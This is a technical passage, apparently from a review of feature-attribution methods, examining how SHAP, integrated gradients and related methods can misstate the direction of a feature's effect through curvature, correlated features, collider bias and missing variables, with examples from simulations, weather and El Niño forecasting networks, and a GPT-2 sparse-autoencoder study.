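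*Null importance* by Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) provides useful terms for these cases. It distinguishes between a feature whose slope is zero at one point, one that has no effect anywhere near that point, and one that the model never uses. Each property implies the one before it, but not the one after it.

| Feature and case | Zero slope here | No effect nearby | Never used | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
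| $x$ in the model $x^2$, at $x=0$ | yes | no | no | −1 |
| $x$ in the model $x^2$, at $x=1$ | no | no | no | 0 |
| $x_3$ in the switching model, at $x_3=0.9$ with $x_6<0$ | yes | yes | no | +0.225 |
| A feature outside the model | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

A feature is certain to receive an attribution of zero only if it has the last of the three properties, and a zero attribution doesn't establish that it has any of them. Raskutti and colleagues define statistical and causal irrelevance separately, because a feature that the model never uses may still be associated with the outcome or affect it.

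### Why no reading of the attribution can fix this

In a linear model, the sign of an attribution is misleading, but a reader can correct it by checking whether the feature is above or below its mean. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, no correction works for curved and interacting effects.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

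Two conditions must also hold. Some of the background sample must lie outside the neighbourhood of the case being explained, and the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

A model with one feature shows the idea of the proof. Let $x$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and consider the attribution at $x=0$. Within 0.2 of that point, the output is either $x$ or $-x$, so it is 0 at $x=0$. Beyond 0.2, the model bends in the same direction on both sides, either down or up, by an extra 3.125 for each further unit of distance. By completeness, the attribution is the output at $x=0$ minus the average output. The $x$ or $-x$ part averages to zero, so only the bend contributes. If the model bends down, the average is −3.125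 × 0.32 = −1 and the attribution is +1, while if it bends up, the attribution is −1.

| Output near the case | Output far from the case | Slope at the case | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | bends down | +1 | +1 |
| falls | bends down | −1 | +1 |
| rises | bends up | +1 | −1 |
| falls | bends up | −1 | −1 |

All four combinations are possible, and changing the bend can produce any other attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, some model in the family has both. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

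Now suppose a reader uses a fixed method to decide, from the attribution, whether the output rises or falls at the case. Call the reader's lowest chance of success over all rising models the specificity, and the lowest chance over all falling models the sensitivity. For any attribution that a rising model can have, there is a falling model with the same one, and the reader must treat the two alike. It follows that

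$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves equality, with one half on each side. Even a reader who knows the case, the background sample and the exact attribution method has no guarantee of doing better than that. The same holds for deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example. In a 2021 study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

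### How often it goes wrong

The theorem concerns the worst model in the family, so attributions could still be a decent guide for the models that people actually fit. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a much simpler family, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$, under a mild condition on the background sample, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between 25 and 50 per cent.

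For $n=2$ and a feature with mean 0 and variance 0.75, the slope at $x=1$ is $2a-1$ and the attribution is $0.25a-1$. Their signs differ whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. The curve alone causes these errors, because in a linear model the signs would never differ at $x=1$, which is above the mean.

They also trained neural networks on five tabular data sets and three sets of images, and used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Simple slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. Like the 2024 sign test of Ragodos and colleagues, this test didn't account for whether a feature was above or below its mean, so even exact attributions for a linear model could score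 at chance. The results therefore don't show how much of SHAP's failure comes from curves and interactions.

### What remains possible

The theorem applies to a single attribution for a single case, so there are still several ways to recover direction. One is to restrict the model to a sum of separate curves, one per feature. Comparing explanations at two nearby inputs then shows the direction of a feature's effect, as it would for the one-feature models in the table above. If features interact, this comparison can give the wrong direction, as the drug example showed.

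Another option is to use the slope. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, the set of slopes at the case being explained, always shows whether the model responds to a sufficiently small change. It can fail for larger changes, and it doesn't help with a tree ensemble, whose output is flat between jumps.

The most general solution is to change the feature and run the model again. Two runs show whether one particular increase raises or lowers the output. Checking that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range takes more runs, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that the number is manageable if the output cannot change faster than some known rate. When that rate is 1, five runs at random points have a 92 per cent chance of detecting a response of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. The number of runs needed grows very quickly when several features may change together, and a similar guarantee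 for ten features takes about 20,000.

In a direct test, the user still has to decide how large a change to consider. In the model $x^2$, raising $x$ from −0.5 to −0.1 lowers the output from 0.25 to 0.01, while raising it from −0.5 to 1.5 increases the output to 2.25. Both results are correct, and which one is useful depends on how far the feature could realistically move.

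## How do correlated features change the sign?

Correlation between features made importance rankings less accurate in simulations, and it can also reverse the sign of an attribution. Knowing the value of one of two correlated features reveals something about the other. The two value functions treat that information differently, so they can give a feature opposite signs for the same prediction by the same model.

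### One case, two attributions

Suppose a model outputs $-0.2x_1+x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. The model might predict house prices from the number of rooms ($x_1$) and the floor area ($x_2$). If two houses have the same area, the one with more rooms is slightly cheaper because its rooms are smaller. But houses with more rooms usually have a larger area too. We want to explain why the model outputs 0.8, compared with a baseline of 0, for a house at (1, 1), which is one standard deviation above average on both features.

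The interventional value function does not use the correlation, so each feature's attribution is its slope times its distance from its mean, which gives −0.2 for $x_1$ and +1 for $x_2$.

Under the conditional value function, someone who knows only that $x_1=1$ expects $x_2$ to be 0.8, and so expects an output of −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. Someone who knows only that $x_2=1$ expects $x_1$ to be 0.8, and so expects an output of −0.16 + 1 = 0.84. The two orders give:

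- Rooms, then area: $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.6, and $x_2$ raises it from 0.6 to 0.8.
- Area, then rooms: $x_2$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.84, and $x_1$ lowers it from 0.84 to 0.8.

The averages are (0.6 − 0.04)/2 = 0.28 for $x_1$ and (0.2 + 0.84)/2 = 0.52 for $x_2$.

| Feature | Slope | Interventional attribution | Conditional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (rooms) | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.28 |
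| $x_2$ (area) | +1 | +1 | +0.52 |

The same steps work for any two slopes $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and any correlation $\rho$, because the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $\rho x_1$:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(\beta_1x_1+\rho\beta_2x_1)+\tfrac12(\beta_1x_1-\rho\beta_1x_2)=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives this formula. Its first term is the interventional attribution, and the rest is credit that moves between the features. Here 0.48 moves from area to rooms, which changes the attribution for rooms from −0.2 to +0.28. For a case at (1, 1), the sign changes whenever the correlation is above one-third.

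With these numbers the formula becomes $\phi_1=0.2x_1+0.08x_2$. If $x_1$ rises by one unit, its attribution rises by 0.2 while the output falls by 0.2. The colours of a dot plot would therefore show the wrong direction for the slope. Across the population, the two value functions give $x_1$ attributions of opposite sign in about 94 per cent of cases.

The conditional attribution doesn't measure the association alone either. On average, the output is 0.6 higher for each extra unit of $x_1$, but the attribution is 0.28 because it mixes this association with the negative slope. The expectations from each feature alone, 0.6 and 0.84, add up to 1.44, which exceeds the output by 0.64 because they count the shared information twice. Shapley's rule subtracts half of this excess from each feature's expectation. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) calls such overlap a redundant interaction and shows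 that the resulting values cannot distinguish redundancy from a real joint effect of two features.

### The dispute over value functions

Kumar and colleagues describe an "indirect influence debate" over whether a feature the model doesn't use should get credit for carrying information about one it does. They mention redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. Suppose a model uses an applicant's neighbourhood but not their ethnicity, and an auditor adds ethnicity to the features to be explained. The conditional value function gives ethnicity credit for its correlation with neighbourhood, which could alert the auditor that neighbourhood is acting as a proxy. The interventional value function gives ethnicity zero credit, because changing it alone would not change the model's output.

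Conditional and interventional importances can differ greatly. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) simulates a model that outputs $2x_1+x_3$ and ignores $x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Importance here is a feature's share of the variance in the output. If $x_2$ is added before $x_1$, it explains $(2\times0.8)^2=2.56$ units of variance, and if it is added afterwards it explains none. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_2$ a conditional importance of 1.28 and $x_1$ one of 2.72. Their interventional importances are 0 and 4.

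In Gnasso's test with 500 cases, $x_2$ was significant in all 60 repetitions under the conditional value function and in 5 per cent of them under the interventional one, which is the expected rate of false positives. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the conditional estimates contained the true value only 77 per cent of the time for $x_1$ and 70 per cent for $x_2$.

When a model ignores a feature, the sign of that feature's conditional attribution depends entirely on its correlation with other features. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that agree with a fixed probability. The model's output is $x_1$, so the slope of $x_2$ is zero. When both features equal 1, the conditional attribution of $x_2$ is +0.2 if the features agree 90% of the time and −0.2 if they agree 10% of the time.

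The interventional value function avoids this problem but tests the model on unrealistic inputs. In the house-price example, it combines $x_1=1$ with floor areas from all houses. About 16 per cent of those areas are at least one standard deviation below average, but only about one in 740 real houses with that many rooms is that small. The function can also create impossible combinations, such as Rozenfeld's example of someone under 16 with a driver's licence.

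This does no harm in a linear model, which follows the same formula everywhere. But a flexible model may make arbitrary predictions where it had no training data, and those predictions affect the attributions. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness. Their models discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases that the SHAP software generated, so the explanations looked fair.

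Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" because the conditional value function also has practical problems. It requires the distribution of the missing features given every possible group of known ones, and 20 features have more than a million groups. The attributions also depend on which features the analyst lists. If the analyst adds an exact copy of floor area to the house-price example and the model ignores the copy, every prediction stays the same. But the conditional attribution of $x_1$ falls from 0.28 to 0.17, and the total for floor area and its copy rises from 0.52 to 0.63.

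Rozenfeld rejects the conditional value function, arguing that it treats a correlation as an influence that runs in both directions. The attribution of rooms is +0.6 if rooms always come first, as though they determined the area, and −0.04 if area always comes first. The conditional attribution averages these two values, which rest on incompatible causal assumptions. Rozenfeld considers unrealistic inputs a practical problem that analysts can often reduce, and therefore prefers the interventional value function.

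The argument is strong against anyone who interprets conditional attributions causally, but weaker against Gnasso, who uses them to measure which features carry information and says the two value functions are suited to different questions.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which fills in the absent features according to how they would respond if someone set the known ones. The result then depends on why the features are correlated. For the house-price example, the calculation gives:

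| Reason for the correlation | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause | −0.2 | +1 |
| $x_2$ influences $x_1$ | −0.12 | +0.92 |
| $x_1$ influences $x_2$ | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Each influences the other | +0.28 | +0.52 |

The attributions equal the interventional ones if the correlated features share a common cause, and the conditional ones if the features influence each other. The model and the data are the same in every row, so under this approach we can't tell from them which sign is right.

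Sometimes researchers know part of the causal order. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) study predictions for cancer patients, where genes influence disease state but not the reverse. They use the conditional value function and allow only the orders in which genes come before disease state. Otherwise, the method can credit disease state with effects that began with the genes. In one simulation, this restriction raised the importance of the genes from half to twice that of another feature.

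*True to the Model or True to the Data?* compared the two value functions on credit risk and on biological discovery, and a different one did better in each. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every study state which Shapley value it computes. They add that a disagreement between two explanations is informative about the model only if both used the same value function and baseline. Saying that a study used SHAP isn't specific enough, because the version for tree models can compute either interventional values or an approximation to conditional ones. According to Gnasso, recent releases compute interventional values by default.

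The interventional value function is the better choice for finding the direction of the fitted model's slope, although curves and interactions can still make the result misleading. A conditional attribution may have the wrong sign even when the model is linear and the feature's value is above its mean.

### When the model's own slope misleads

A negative slope in an accurate model does not always mean that the feature lowers the outcome, or even that the two are associated. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test, although their doctor asked them not to. Each patient's glucose reading is

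$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the simulation, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has nothing to do with who they are. The best possible prediction from both features is

$$P(Y=1\mid G,C)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4\,(G-0.4C-109.3)}}.$$

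For a patient with a reading of 140, this gives very different probabilities depending on breakfast:

| Carbohydrate | Average reading without diabetes | Average reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at a reading of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97 | 137 | 99.9% |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 94% |
| 100 | 125 | 165 | 2% |

A large breakfast is enough to explain a high glucose reading. The model therefore correctly predicts a lower risk of diabetes when carbohydrate intake is higher and the reading is the same, even though eating a large breakfast doesn't protect anyone from diabetes.

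Glucose is a collider here, meaning a variable affected by two causes, in this case diabetes and breakfast. The two causes are independent among all patients, but among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. This artificial association is called collider bias. Carbohydrate is a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Martin and Haufe treat suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon, and count a feature as a suppressor if a path through a collider connects it to the outcome.

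For the patient with a glucose reading of 140 and a carbohydrate intake of 100, the predicted probability of diabetes is 0.02, against a baseline of 0.15. Given only the glucose reading, the probability would be 0.61. Given only the carbohydrate intake, it would stay at 0.15. The conditional attribution of carbohydrate is therefore half of (0.15 − 0.15) plus half of (0.02 − 0.61), or −0.30, and that of glucose is +0.17. In a dot plot, high-carbohydrate breakfasts would appear on the left, as though they reduced the risk.

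Switching to the interventional value function would not remove the negative pattern, because the model's output does fall as carbohydrate rises. The pattern describes the model accurately, but it is a mistake to read it as the effect of carbohydrate on diabetes.

One way to avoid collider bias is to assess each feature on its own. Carbohydrate would then get zero, but so could features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with an outcome equal to $X_1X_2$, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their example doesn't quite work as stated, because learning that $X_1=1$ raises the expected outcome from 0.25 to 0.5, but it does work if the features are −1 or +1. Knowing one feature then gives no information about the product, while knowing both determines it.

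### Setting the context instead of observing it

Martin and Haufe's own solution keeps the combinations but changes how the other features enter. For each group $S$ of other features, they define the contribution of feature $X_j$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\mathrm{do}(S)],$$

and average these contributions with Shapley's usual weights. The notation $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ to their values, which cuts them off from their normal causes. This differs from the interventional value function, which changes only the inputs to a model. Here the imagined intervention is on the patient. The scored feature, $X_j$, remains an ordinary observation. Martin and Haufe call the result cc-Shapley, for causal context.

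If a doctor could fix a patient's glucose directly, the reading would no longer depend on diabetes or breakfast, so it could not create an association between them. The cc-Shapley value of carbohydrate is zero for every patient. Glucose still receives +0.17 in the example above, because knowing what the patient ate helps the doctor interpret the reading. The two values add up to 0.17, but the prediction is 0.13 below the baseline, so cc-Shapley values do not satisfy local accuracy. Martin and Haufe accept this because the bias disappears only if the scored feature and its context are treated differently.

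Collider bias can also reverse a real association. In another of their simulations, a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both diabetes and body mass affect two blood-sugar measurements. On its own, a high body mass index correctly indicates a higher risk. Once either blood-sugar measurement is known, a high body mass index partly explains a high reading and so lowers the predicted risk. The Shapley value averages these contributions, and the negative ones outweigh the positive one, so a high body mass index tends to get a negative Shapley value, although its cc-Shapley value is positive.

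Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and examined how a second feature changed the slope of the first. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the slope far from its value when the first feature was considered alone, but setting the second feature's value left the slope unchanged. In real data on eight proteins, the protein PKC had a slightly positive association with the target protein, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. cc-Shapley kept the positive association. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because cc-Shapley relied on a causal diagram that the researchers assumed was correct.

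The method requires a diagram of which variables influence which others, and it assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of them. Algorithms can sometimes recover the diagram from data, as one did for the random linear systems, but drawing it generally requires expert knowledge. The method also takes a lot of computation. With eight features, each feature has 128 possible contexts, and every context requires two fitted models.

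cc-Shapley values are not causal effects, even when the diagram is correct. Glucose gets a high value because it indicates diabetes, although in this example lowering it would not cure the disease. A different method, do-Shapley, counts only causal contributions and gives zero to both glucose and carbohydrate. Those zeros are suitable for choosing a treatment but useless for making a diagnosis.

### Discounts that seem to drive customers away

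In the SHAP documentation article *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show how missing and redundant variables can mislead a business. They simulated 10,000 customers and trained boosted trees on eight features to predict whether each customer would renew a subscription. They also simulated how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer encountered, but did not give the model these two variables.

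By mean absolute attribution, the three most important features were the discount, advertising spending and the number of bugs reported. The plots of attribution against feature value were misleading for all three:

| Feature | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal | Cause of the mismatch | Could the data repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | negative | slightly positive | product need not measured | no |
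| Bugs reported | positive | none | product need and bugs encountered not measured | no |
| Advertising | positive | none | overlap with usage and recent upgrades | yes |
| Sales calls | positive but too weak | positive | overlap with customer interactions | yes |
| Economy | positive | positive | no mismatch | not needed |

Sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who seemed to have little need for the product, and those customers were less likely to renew anyway. In the simulation's code, even the largest possible discount, 50 per cent, adds only 0.175 to the log-odds of renewal. One standard deviation of product need adds 1.26, about seven times as much. Product need was not one of the model's inputs, so the model associated larger discounts with a lower chance of renewal. Customers who needed the product also used it more and reported more bugs, so more bug reports predicted a higher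 chance of renewal.

These patterns helped predict renewals. Neither value function would make them reliable evidence about causes, because the missing variable is not among the features.

The estimate for advertising was easier to correct. The company advertised more to customers who used the product heavily or had recently upgraded, and the data recorded both usage and upgrades. The model relied on advertising because advertising spend reflected several real influences on renewal at once. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which predicts both advertising and renewal from the other features, then tests whether the unexplained part of advertising is related to the unexplained part of renewal. They found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). The same method still gave a large negative effect for discounts, because it too needs measurements of every variable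 that influences both the feature and the outcome, and some of these were missing for discounts.

Sales calls needed the opposite treatment. Calls led to further interactions with the customer, which also encouraged renewal, and the model attributed most of the calls' effect to those interactions. When Dillon and colleagues refitted the model with sales calls as its only feature, the attributions matched the true effect much better. This worked because the simulation assigned calls at random. If staff had called their most promising customers, the simpler model would have exaggerated the effect.

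To measure the effect of discounts, the company would need data on product need or a source of random variation in discounts, such as an experiment that offers them by lottery. The estimated effect of the economy was correct because the economy varied independently of everything else, much as a feature in an experiment would.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that when the causal diagram is unknown, controlling for another feature is generally safer than leaving it out, because an unnecessary control tends to hide or split an effect, while a missing one tends to create a false effect. The breakfast example is an exception, because carbohydrate has no association with diabetes until the analyst controls for glucose, which creates a false effect.

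## Does the split between importance and direction appear in neural networks?

Software can calculate a neural network's slopes exactly, so researchers can check attributions against them. The signs of the attributions and slopes differ both in a network that forecasts a simple weather-like system and in a study of features inside a language model, though the evidence from the language model is weaker.

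### Slopes and the methods built on them

The studies compare Shapley values with the gradient, the set of local slopes at one input, and with two methods built on it. Input times gradient multiplies each slope by the feature's value, or by its distance from a baseline. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each average by the feature's distance from the baseline.

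For the model $x_1x_2$ at (1, −2), where the output is −2, and with a baseline of (0, 0), the methods give:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −2 | +1 | not meaningful |
| Input times gradient | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Exact Shapley values | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Only the gradient shows that a higher $x_2$ would raise the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they can disagree when features interact in other ways. For the model $x_1^2x_2$ with the same baseline, $x_1$ receives two-thirds of the output under integrated gradients and half under Shapley values.

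### A forecast with known equations

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the Lorenz-63 system in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. Its state consists of three numbers that change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac83z.$$

Over time the state traces two lobes, like the wings of a butterfly. Near the centre, a tiny change in the state can determine which lobe it enters next.

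Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast all three numbers 0.25 time units ahead from the current state. Its R² on new data, the share of the variation that its forecasts account for, was 0.9999. Because the equations are known, they could also calculate the true system's slopes, which show how a small change in each number now would alter each number later. They put these slopes into the formulas for input times gradient and integrated gradients in place of the network's own. This gave them three reference explanations that do not depend on the network.

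They then compared the references with seven explanation methods at 500 states. Each method gives nine numbers per state, one for each pair of an input and an output. The correlations between methods sorted them into three groups:

- The network's gradient matched the true slopes.
- Input times gradient matched the reference built from its formula. So did layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer.
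- Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values matched the reference that averages true slopes along a path from the average state.

The groups were much more distinct when the signs were kept. Correlations between the gradient group and the input-times-gradient group were between −0.08 and 0.02 for signed values but reached 0.35 for absolute values. The methods therefore agree somewhat about which inputs matter but hardly at all about the direction of their effects.

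Higgs and colleagues also scored the methods on sign agreement, how often they picked out the most influential input, and rank correlation across the inputs at each state. For sign agreement, they left out the weakest quarter of the true slopes, whose signs are mostly numerical noise. Each family of methods did best against the reference built from its own formula, so no method was most accurate in general.

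### Why the signs separate

Much of this follows from the equations. The rate of change of $z$ contains the product $xy$, so its slope with respect to $y$ is $x$, which is positive on one lobe and negative on the other. The table compares two mirrored states, using the average state ($x = y = 0$) as the baseline.

| State | Product $xy$ | Slope with respect to $y$ | Shapley value of $y$ from the product |
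|---|---|---|---|
| $x=8,\ y=8$ | 64 | +8 | +32 |
| $x=-8,\ y=-8$ | 64 | −8 | +32 |

The Shapley value is the same on both lobes, and its sign is wrong on one of them. Its size doesn't have this problem, because the slope is equally steep on both.

The same thing happens in the forecasts. Reversing the signs of $x$ and $y$ produces a mirrored path with the same $z$. The effects of $x$ and $y$ on the future $z$ therefore reverse between mirrored states, while their Shapley values stay the same. For their effects on the future $x$ and $y$, the slopes stay the same and the Shapley values reverse. In these six of the nine input–output pairs, an exact Shapley value for the true system has the wrong sign in one state of each mirrored pair, so sign agreement over the whole system is 50 per cent. This figure follows from the symmetry. Higgs and colleagues do not report it, but it is consistent with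 the near-zero signed correlations, because input times gradient has the same symmetry.

Higgs and colleagues added up the absolute attributions across the three outputs, and both Shapley values and integrated gradients ranked $y$ as the most important input. Most of this importance came from the influence of $y$ on the future $z$, which only the separate, signed maps showed. A bar chart of these totals would have led a forecaster to the right variable without showing that its effect reverses from one lobe to the other.

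The results also depended on the baseline. When they replaced the average state with an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe, integrated gradients gave almost no importance to states near that baseline and much more to states on the right lobe. When they computed Shapley values against a background of real states close to the one being explained, the map of importance looked like the map of gradients. A local background therefore makes Shapley values more useful for finding where the system is sensitive, but it probably won't correct their signs, which still depend on whether the case lies above or below the background average.

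### Accurate forecasts with inaccurate slopes

Higgs and colleagues found that the network's explanations agreed least with the physical references on the stable parts of the lobes, where its forecasts were best. They conclude that agreement depends on how the system stretches and turns small changes at each point, and that forecasting accuracy does not predict it. The true slopes are also small on the lobes, so the same size of error in a slope probably matters more there.

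A network can be accurate and still have poor slopes because training rewards it for getting the output right, not the rate at which the output changes. Suppose the true rule is $x$, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the fitted model is

$$f(x)=x+0.008\sin(125x).$$

The model's error never exceeds 0.008, and its R² is 0.9999, the same as the Lorenz network's. But its slope is $1+\cos(125x)$, which ranges from 0 to 2, while the true slope is always 1. So even a perfect explanation of the model's slopes would describe the true rule poorly.

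Lorenz-63 is about the easiest possible case, with three variables, no noise and exact equations. Results for full weather models are mixed. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison for the storm Xynthia in which a neural network's gradients identified the same narrow band of moisture as a physics-based model. In a 2026 comparison, the gradients of the forecasting network GraphCast were numerically exact but overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold. Using gradients avoids confusing an attribution with a slope, but every error in what the network learned carries over to its gradients.

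### A direction that changes nothing

Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, ask whether an explanation shows how to change a forecast. They treat the attributions as a direction in which to change all the inputs at once. For the model $x_1-x_2$ at (1, −1), with an average input of (0, 0), each input contributes +1 to the output of 2, so both integrated gradients and SHAP give (1, 1). But raising both inputs by the same amount doesn't change the output. The gradient, (1, −1), is the direction that changes it fastest.

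They tested this on networks that forecast sea temperatures in the eastern tropical Pacific ten months ahead. The data came from a simplified climate model, which supplied 10,000 years of training data with 2,162 inputs at each time. All three kinds of network had an R² above 0.95. For the most extreme El Niño (an unusual warming of these waters) in the test period, Hui and colleagues calculated how much a tiny push along each explanation would change the forecast, as a share of the largest change that any push of that size could produce:

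| Explanation | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Average gradient outer product | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

GradientSHAP is a version of SHAP that averages integrated gradients over many background states. The gradient scores 1 by definition. With so many inputs, a random direction would score only about 0.02, so the attributions contain some information about how to change the forecast. Still, a push in the direction they give is only between one-seventh and half as effective as a push of the same size along the gradient. The score also ignores whether the forecast goes up or down, and it covers a single event.

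The gradient also has a weakness, because it describes only small changes. In a second test, Hui and colleagues kept only the part of the ocean's departure from average that lay along the explanation. They then checked whether that part alone reproduced the difference between the original forecast and the forecast for the average state. A score of 1 means an exact match. The gradient scored 0.87 for the fully connected network but 0.20 for the convolutional network and 0.04 for the transformer. GradientSHAP scored 0.16 for the fully connected network, close to 0 for the convolutional network and 0.60 for the transformer.

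Their own method, the average gradient outer product, scored between 0.83 and 0.95. It uses slopes from the whole training set to find the combinations of inputs to which the network responds most, then measures how much of each is present in the case. In a linear model, the resulting pattern lies along the gradient, but its sign depends on which way the case departs from average. The relative signs of the inputs are therefore right, though the whole pattern may be reversed. Pushing the climate model itself along such a pattern generally produced a strong El Niño ten months later, and pushing it the opposite way could prevent one. They ran this experiment only for their own method, so it does not show how a SHAP pattern would have performed.

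### Features inside a language model

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, few of which have a clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Many of these features respond to something a person can name. Researchers look for the features behind a behaviour by training a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the text from the feature activations. They can also change a feature's activation, either by setting it to zero (ablation) or by adding to it (steering).

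*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used interventions to test SHAP on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, which it did with 76 per cent accuracy. They averaged the probe's signed SHAP attributions over 2,000 sentences, with 100 other sentences as the background. Then they steered each of 116 features separately and measured how far the language model shifted towards "wonderful" and away from "awful" as its next word.

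The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the effect of steering, computed from absolute values for size and from signed values for direction.

| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean SHAP value | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | Mean SHAP value | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
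| Small neural network | Input times gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

With the linear probe, SHAP tracked the size of the effects but not their direction, while the probe's weights tracked direction but not size. The correlations of 0.26, 0.41 and 0.28 remained significant after correction for the number of tests within each probe, but none is strong. The smallest, 0.26, accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in ranks.

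In a repeat with ten random draws of 20 features, the average correlations for the linear probe were similar, at 0.26 and −0.02 for SHAP and 0.14 and 0.32 for the weights. But none of the 80 individual tests for the linear probe or the 70 for the neural probe was significant after correction. With 20 features, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even before correction, so these results are weak evidence either way. The results for all 116 features are better evidence, although they come from one model, one autoencoder and one task.

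For the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed much more closely with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the effects of steering. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that any of them is right. All three measure departures from a baseline, so they can easily be wrong in the same way.

### A likely reason for the reversed pattern

The definitions in the study suggest why SHAP lost the direction. This explanation is an inference, which Xie and Al-Moubayed did not test. A linear probe is a linear model, so the mean signed SHAP value of feature $j$ is again

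$$\Phi_j=w_j(\bar x_j-\mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean over the 2,000 sentences explained and $\mu_j$ is its mean over the 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the two means differ only by chance.

Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and is active in one sentence in ten, always with a strength of 1. Its mean activation over the 2,000 sentences will be close to 0.10. If 12 of the 100 background sentences activate it, its mean SHAP value is 2 × (0.10 − 0.12) = −0.04. If 8 of them do, the value is +0.04. The sign depends on which background sentences the researchers drew, and it would be just as arbitrary for a weight of −2.

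The size is less arbitrary. If $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the feature, the typical size of the chance difference gives

$$\text{standard deviation of }\Phi_j\approx|w_j|\,\sigma_j\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{2000}}\approx0.10\,|w_j|\,\sigma_j.$$

Features with large weights and wide spreads therefore tend to have large mean SHAP values, whether positive or negative. Steering depended on spread in a similar way, because Xie and Al-Moubayed pushed features harder if their activations normally go higher. A probe weight doesn't reflect how high a feature's activation normally goes, which may be why it tracked direction better than size.

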